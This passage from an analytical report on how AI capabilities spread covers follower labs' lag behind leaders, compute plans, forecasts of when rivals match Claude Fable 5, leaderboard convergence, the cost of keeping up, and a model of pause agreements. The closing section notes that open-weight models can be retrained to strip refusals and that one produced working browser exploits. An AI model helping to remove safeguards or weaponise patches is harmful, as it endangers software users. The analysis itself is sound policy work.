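Nvidia has a strong commercial reason to support developers that trail the leaders. Kan and colleagues argue that Anthropic and OpenAI will take a growing share of new computing capacity, which could leave Nvidia with two major customers, or seven counting the large cloud companies. Nearly all of the seven are trying to build their own processors. Free models create other buyers for Nvidia's processors, much as Google's free Android software created more users for its search engine.

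Nvidia is acting on this interest by giving away training data, planning to invest in Motif, and publishing instructions for running Motif 3 faster with Nvidia's own software. Kan and colleagues also describe a $500 billion preliminary agreement with large investors, which could let labs such as Thinking Machines buy processors with money from pension funds and insurers. But Nvidia needs many customers, and they don't have to match the frontier, since a national lab that stays a year behind also buys processors.

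South Korea plans to build far more computing capacity than its model contest used. In July 2026 it announced a $919 billion programme for 8.4 gigawatts of data centres by 2029 and 18.4 gigawatts by 2035. SK Group is to build 5 gigawatts of the first phase, GS Group 2.4 and Naver 1. Kan and colleagues have identified three active sites with a planned total of 4.4 gigawatts, and consider the timetable aggressive but achievable.

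Even 1% of the 2029 capacity would be 84 megawatts, more than 40 times what Motif's cluster draws. If the cost of a given capability falls 20-fold a year, ten times the compute shortens a follower's lag by about nine months, as long as the leader's compute stays the same. But Kan and colleagues expect Korea to sell much of the capacity to Anthropic or OpenAI, which would also help the leaders. Korea also has no competitive large-scale maker of advanced AI processors, so it will depend on Nvidia.

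Small developers may depend most on Chinese labs continuing to publish, since those labs described many of the methods used in Motif 3. According to Epoch AI, DeepSeek's release of R1 led several Chinese competitors to open their models, and Baidu gave up its commitment to closed ones. Such policies can reverse quickly, as they did at Meta and Alibaba.

If a lab that depends on others' data and methods stopped receiving new ones, it could keep using everything already public but would miss later improvements. With the growth rates that Fogelson and colleagues use, a developer on a fixed budget advances at 55% of the leader's pace. If it gained only from cheaper hardware and invented nothing itself, it would advance at about 13% of the leader's pace. Their convergence result still holds in theory as long as some shared progress continues, but at that rate convergence could take many decades.

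### How to tell who is right

Tests with a maximum score can't show whether small developers are keeping up, because both papers predict that scores on them will converge. Task length and the ECI are better measures, especially for labs whose budgets stay roughly flat. If these labs fall another four to seven months behind each year, the leaders' spending is the deciding factor. A steady lag would mean that borrowing or better methods are offsetting that spending.

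Motif 4, due in the first quarter of 2027, could be an early test of the spending argument. If the argument is right and Motif trains the model with about as much compute as Motif 3, the lag on the AAII should grow from six months to roughly nine or ten. Another six-month lag would be only weak evidence against the argument, because measurement error alone can shift a lag by a couple of months. Motif would also have to disclose how much compute it used.

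If the speed-up at Anthropic appears at other leaders but not among followers, AI-assisted research is probably helping the leaders pull ahead. If everyone speeds up together, the assistants are spreading as fast as other tools do. Restrictions on access allow a more direct comparison. If followers take clearly longer to match models that leaders withheld from outside developers than models that anyone could rent, then much of the catch-up depended on access to answers from the leaders' models.

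## What should forecasts of diffusion and competition assume?

Until we have better evidence from Motif 4 and its rivals, forecasts of how an AI capability will spread have to start from the lags seen in 2026. The choice of test matters more than the method of extrapolation, because a follower can reach a given level on the AAII half a year before reaching the same level on a broader measure.

### When others will reach Claude Fable 5's level

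Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. A follower with a constant lag reaches the same level one lag later. If the lag is growing, the estimate becomes

arrival date = release date + L + r × s

Here L is the follower's most recent lag in months, and r is the number of months that lag grows each year. The value of r is 4.4 to 7.4 for a lab on a flat budget and about zero for a lab whose spending keeps pace with the leaders. The last term, s, is the number of years between the frontier level the follower last matched and the new target.

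Moonshot, the best open-weight developer, has already caught up with Claude Fable on the AAII. It opened access to Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October and promised the weights by 4 November. The model scored 55 on version 4.3.2 of the index, two points more than Claude Fable 5.1 (Willison 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*). The older Fable 5 had scored 50 on version 4.3 in September. The wait after Fable 5's release was four and a half months. Raschka's figure of 93 days is consistent with this, because 93 days before 3 December is 1 September, well after that release.

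On the ECI the date is still an estimate, since Epoch's September data don't include Kimi K3.1 Pro. Kimi K3 scored 157.3 in July and needed 5.2 more points to reach Fable 5's 162.5. At Moonshot's usual pace of 13.8 points a year, that takes

5.2 / 13.8 × 12 ≈ 4.5 months

which gives the end of November 2026. The uncertainty in Kimi K3's score alone stretches this from late September to early February. Private tests suggest a later date. *How far behind are open models?*, the comparison of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of 8 to 10 months on those, which would mean February to April 2027.

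Motif can serve as an example of a well-run small national lab. In August, Motif 3 was six months behind on the AAII, which put it level with the frontier of mid-February. Fable 5 came out about four months after that. If Motif's budget stays flat, its lag grows by 1.4 to 2.4 months over those four months, and it would reach Fable 5's level in January or February 2027. This is just about possible, since Motif plans to release its next model in the first quarter of 2027. On broader tests the starting lag is nine to twelve months, and Motif would reach that level between March and December 2027.

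A typical national programme starts 8 to 16 months behind, depending on the team and the test. The same calculation gives these ranges, whose early ends assume that the lag stays constant:

| Follower | On the AAII | On broader or held-out tests |
|---|---|---|
| Best open-weight developer | Reached in October 2026 | October 2026 to April 2027 |
| Well-run small national lab | First quarter of 2027 | March to December 2027 |
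| Typical national programme | February to May 2027 | October 2027 to June 2028 |

For general capability, reasonable single guesses are January 2027 for the best open-weight developer, summer 2027 for the small lab and early 2028 for the typical programme. The last guess applies only to programmes that keep aiming for a model this strong.

The next table changes the assumptions for the small lab:

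| Assumptions | Arrival |
|---|---|
| Lag of six months, constant | December 2026 |
| Lag of six months, growing with the leaders' spending | January to February 2027 |
| Lag of 12 months, constant | June 2027 |
| Lag of 12 months, growing with the leaders' spending | September to December 2027 |
| Lag of 12 months, plus the loss of everything the lab borrows | May 2028 |

Replacing the AAII with a broader measure adds six months. The leaders' spending adds about two months on the AAII and four to six on the broader measure. Losing all borrowed data and methods would add even more, but that is an extreme case. Forecasters should therefore choose a measure before arguing about trends.

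All these dates are for building such a model. Anyone with enough processors can run Kimi K3.1 Pro as soon as its weights are released, so access to a capability spreads much faster than the ability to produce it.

### The predictions of summer 2026

In June 2026 Elon Musk wrote on X that a Chinese rival to Claude Fable 5 would "probably" arrive in the first quarter of 2027. Z.ai's founder, Tang Jie, replied that it "won't take that long". Shen in the *South China Morning Post* and Tom's Hardware in *CEO of Chinese Anthropic rival tells Elon Musk* both took this to mean before the end of 2026.

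ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* describes the same exchange as a prediction about Mythos, the more restricted model. Fable 5 and Mythos differ little in general ability. In July scaling01 put Fable 5 at 160 on the ECI, one point below the estimate for Mythos Preview, and thought Fable 5 was probably a smaller model distilled from Mythos.

| Forecaster | Event | Predicted date | 90% interval |
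|---|---|---|---|
| Musk | Chinese model matches Fable 5 | First quarter of 2027 | – |
| Tang | Chinese model matches Fable 5 | Before the end of 2026 | – |
| scaling01, from the trend of all Chinese labs | ECI of 161 | 7 March 2027 | 28 December 2026 to 18 June 2027 |
| scaling01, from Moonshot's trend | ECI of 161 | 23 December 2026 | 7 November 2026 to 22 February 2027 |
| scaling01, from Z.ai's trend | ECI of 161 | 31 December 2026 | 24 October 2026 to 21 April 2027 |
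| Doubleword | Open-weight lag on the AAII reaches zero | 3 December 2026 | – |

On the AAII, Tang's forecast came true ten weeks before the deadline, although the model came from Moonshot rather than Tang's own company. Artificial Analysis based that score on ten tests. Version 5 of the index drops three of them, including SciCode and the test of long documents, and adds FrontierCode 2.0 and Terminal-Bench-Science, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*. Kimi K3.1 Pro is 12 points behind the leader on version 5, compared with three points before. The October result is therefore less secure than it looked, although Kimi K3.1 Pro may still be above Fable 5's level, because the leader is now Claude Opus 5.5, a newer model than Fable 5.

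The ECI forecasts were still unresolved in early December. Kimi K3.1 Pro might already have passed 161, and the central forecast dates for Moonshot and Z.ai were two to four weeks away.

No good evidence shows that GLM-5.3 matches Mythos in cybersecurity, the field in which Mythos alarmed governments. The lag Barry reports in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* puts GLM-5.3 level with the closed frontier of March or April, about when Anthropic launched Mythos Preview. That estimate is too rough to show whether GLM-5.3 is stronger or weaker than Mythos.

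Doubleword's half-joking prediction failed, since the gap on 3 December was about three months. In the same post, *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026*, Dborin (2026) also averaged the lag over 18 benchmarks and found it almost flat, at just under five months for the whole period. Much of the improvement on the single index came from coding. Assuming a constant lag would have given a much closer forecast than extending the single index's trend in a straight line.

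### What leaderboards show about competition

Followers compete with each other as well as with the leaders, and a public ranking shows each developer where it is weak. *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (Raman, Fang and Chen, 2026) studies whether developers respond by improving most where they trail. It uses Arena's vote-based ratings from March 2024 to September 2026 in eight categories, such as coding, mathematics and creative writing.

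Each time a developer replaced its top model, they compared the improvement in each category with the old model's gap to its best rival:

improvement = β × gap + usual level for that developer and category + general progress in that category

They estimated β at 0.48 from 106 such replacements, so a category with a gap ten points larger improved by 4.8 points more. The estimate was positive for 10 of the 12 developers with enough releases to study.

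Chance errors in the ratings could contribute to this result through regression to the mean, but they don't seem to explain it. If a model's coding rating comes out too low by chance, its gap to the best rival looks too large, and so does the improvement when the next model arrives. To measure this effect, Raman and colleagues split 116,257 individual votes at random into two halves and calculated the ratings separately from each. Both halves describe the same models, so any "improvement" from one to the other is noise. Its slope was only about 0.10, far below 0.48, though the votes covered only four months and three of the eight categories.

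This check can't rule out one kind of regression to the mean. A developer may release a model that is unusually weak at mathematics for that company, then return to its normal standard with the next one. Raman and colleagues' follow-up analysis suggests this explanation. They separated each gap into the developer's own weakness and the rival's strength, and found that only the weakness predicted improvement (the coefficient for the rival's strength was −0.08, with a standard error of 0.12). If rivalry were driving the catch-up, we would expect a stronger rival to bring a larger improvement.

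The gaps between the leader and lower-ranked models have also narrowed. From July 2024 to September 2026, the gap to the 10th-ranked model fell by 53%, to the 20th by 61%, and to the 50th by 66%. The number of developers within 100 points of the leader, close enough to win at least 36% of votes against it, grew 2.4-fold. Usage also became less concentrated on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models, where the effective number of developers in use grew 2.7-fold between January 2025 and August 2026.

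Raman and colleagues don't claim that leaderboards caused any of this. Voters may also fail to notice the difference between two good answers to a short question, so models with similar Arena ratings could still differ widely on long projects. A forecast of competition can reasonably assume that more developers will be good enough for everyday use and that an unusual weakness will shrink by about half with the next release, but not that the models will become interchangeable. Of 104 combinations of developer and category, 29 stayed above or below expectation in every quarter. Anthropic, for instance, was always weaker in the English category than its overall rating would suggest.

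### Can every major state afford it?

Kan and colleagues conclude from Motif's $15 million computing bill that training a strong open model is "obviously well within budget for every major nation state". They are right about a single model. Even if only one team in four does as well as Motif, as in South Korea, a government could pay for all four teams' computing with $60 million. Salaries, earlier models and failed runs would add to that, but a large country could still afford it.

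The comparison they have in mind is with other open models, however. Motif 3 was 16 points below the best closed model when it came out, and a state that wants to stay even that close has to keep paying. To hold its lag constant, a lab must raise its spending as fast as the leaders do, which is about threefold a year. Suppose that it trains one model a year:

| Year | Computing cost at a constant lag | Total so far |
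|---|---|---|
| 1 | $15 million | $15 million |
| 2 | $45 million | $60 million |
| 3 | $135 million | $195 million |
| 4 | $405 million | $600 million |
| 5 | $1.2 billion | $1.8 billion |

South Korea's contest has a total budget of about $350 million, which would cover one lab for three years. The later figures are probably too high, because the leaders don't put all their extra money into larger training runs. But even if spending only had to double each year, the fifth model would cost $240 million.

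If the budget instead stays flat, five models would cost $75 million, and the fifth would be 18 to 30 months further behind than the first. That may be sensible for a government that mainly wants a working model nobody can switch off. Kan and colleagues also base their case for national models on the risk of dependence. They warn that a country relying on other people's open models could be stuck with old ones in 2028 if the developers stop publishing.

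Forecasts of which countries can afford to develop AI should treat entering the field and keeping up as separate questions. Dozens of countries could pay for a lab like Motif, but far fewer are likely to pay for five years of keeping up. For those that would, finding a team as good as Motif's may be harder than finding the money.

### How long a pause could last

A short lag is also an obstacle to slowing AI down, because a country that pauses may lose its lead. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models how much time a six-month lead provides. The model is set in a future period in which AI systems can already automate machine-learning engineering. When the leader stops, the follower goes on at this speed:

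follower's speed = own research + δ × gap

The second term is diffusion, meaning everything the follower learns from the leader's work. Each month, diffusion closes a fixed fraction δ of the remaining gap, 10.6% in the main example. The diffusion share is the percentage of the follower's progress that comes from diffusion when the pause begins. Gan puts it at 81%.

Diffusion slows as the follower catches up, because there is less left to learn from the leader. If diffusion provides 80% of the follower's original speed and its own research stays constant, then by the time it has closed half the gap it moves at 0.2 + 0.4 = 60% of that speed. This slowdown is why a six-month lead lasts for 12 months after the leader stops. If all of the follower's original speed came from its own research and stayed constant, it would catch up in six months.

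Gan inferred the 81% share, rather than measuring it, from the six-month lead and the 12-month catch-up, which are judgments by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In a simpler version of the model with constant research speed, a lead of four months with the same 12-month catch-up would imply a share of 94%, and a lead of eight months would imply 58%.

Now suppose that both countries agree to pause, but the follower secretly breaks the agreement. The leader has to discover this and restart before the follower catches up. If the secret programme starts when the pause does, the leader has 12 months. But both countries keep adding processors, which Gan assumes double every six months, so a programme that starts later goes faster. If it starts one year into the pause, the leader has 8.6 months, and after two years only 5.7, although the gap in capability hasn't changed.

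Less time means that inspectors have to find violations faster, which costs more. If they would find a secret programme at an average rate of m times a month, and the leader has w months to react, the chance of catching it in time is

1 − e^(−m × w)

With Gan's assumed costs and benefits, a 32% chance of detection is enough to deter cheating, so m × w must be at least 0.383. Neither country gains enough from the agreement to justify an m above 0.0556, so w must be at least 0.383 / 0.0556 = 6.9 months. The available time falls below this minimum 18.9 months into the pause.

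The result is very sensitive to the assumptions:

| Change to the main example | Agreement holds until month |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never starts |
| Restarting takes two months | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Both countries do the same safety research | 25.5 |
| Diffusion share of 61% | 8.0 |
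| Diffusion share of 41% | 2.5 |
| No diffusion | Never starts |

The diffusion share deserves the most attention. The follower in the main example is very weak on its own, doing only as much research as 1.7% of the leader's computing power would produce. In Gan's model, research speed rises with the square root of computing power, so a follower with a tenth of the leader's computing power would do research at √0.1 = 32% of the leader's pace. That falls between the rows for diffusion shares of 61% (a pace of 27%) and 41% (a pace of 42%). With such a follower, the agreement would last two and a half to eight months.

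Negotiators therefore can't work out how much time they have from a backward lag of six months alone. A lab like Motif, which borrows most of its data and methods, would slow down a lot if the leaders stopped. The large Chinese labs, which invented many of those methods, would probably slow down less.

Gan acknowledges that the dates are illustrations. No evidence supports the values chosen for the two countries' costs and benefits, and in one version with much higher risks, the agreement can work only between months 6.1 and 10.4. A 32% chance of being caught may deter a government that calculates as the model assumes, but if the government cheated anyway, it would have a 68% chance of succeeding. The dates are less believable than the qualitative result, which is that inspections have to get faster during a pause if computing power keeps growing.

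### Safeguards that only the leaders apply

Open-weight models are six to seven months behind the leading models in cybersecurity, so the leaders' safeguards against helping with cyberattacks delay wider access to that help by roughly that long. The safeguards can't prevent wider access, because people who download an open-weight model can retrain it to remove its refusals. In October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the update.

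Followers can add their own safeguards. *Near the Frontier, With Its Hacking Skills Deliberately Trimmed* (Maier, 2026) describes how Moonshot deliberately reduced Kimi K3.1 Pro's ability to write working exploits before the planned release of its weights. This should be harder to undo than a refusal, because the user has to teach the model the skill again, but outsiders could not test it before the weights came out. A government that relies on the leaders' safeguards alone should plan to have vulnerable software repaired within about six months.
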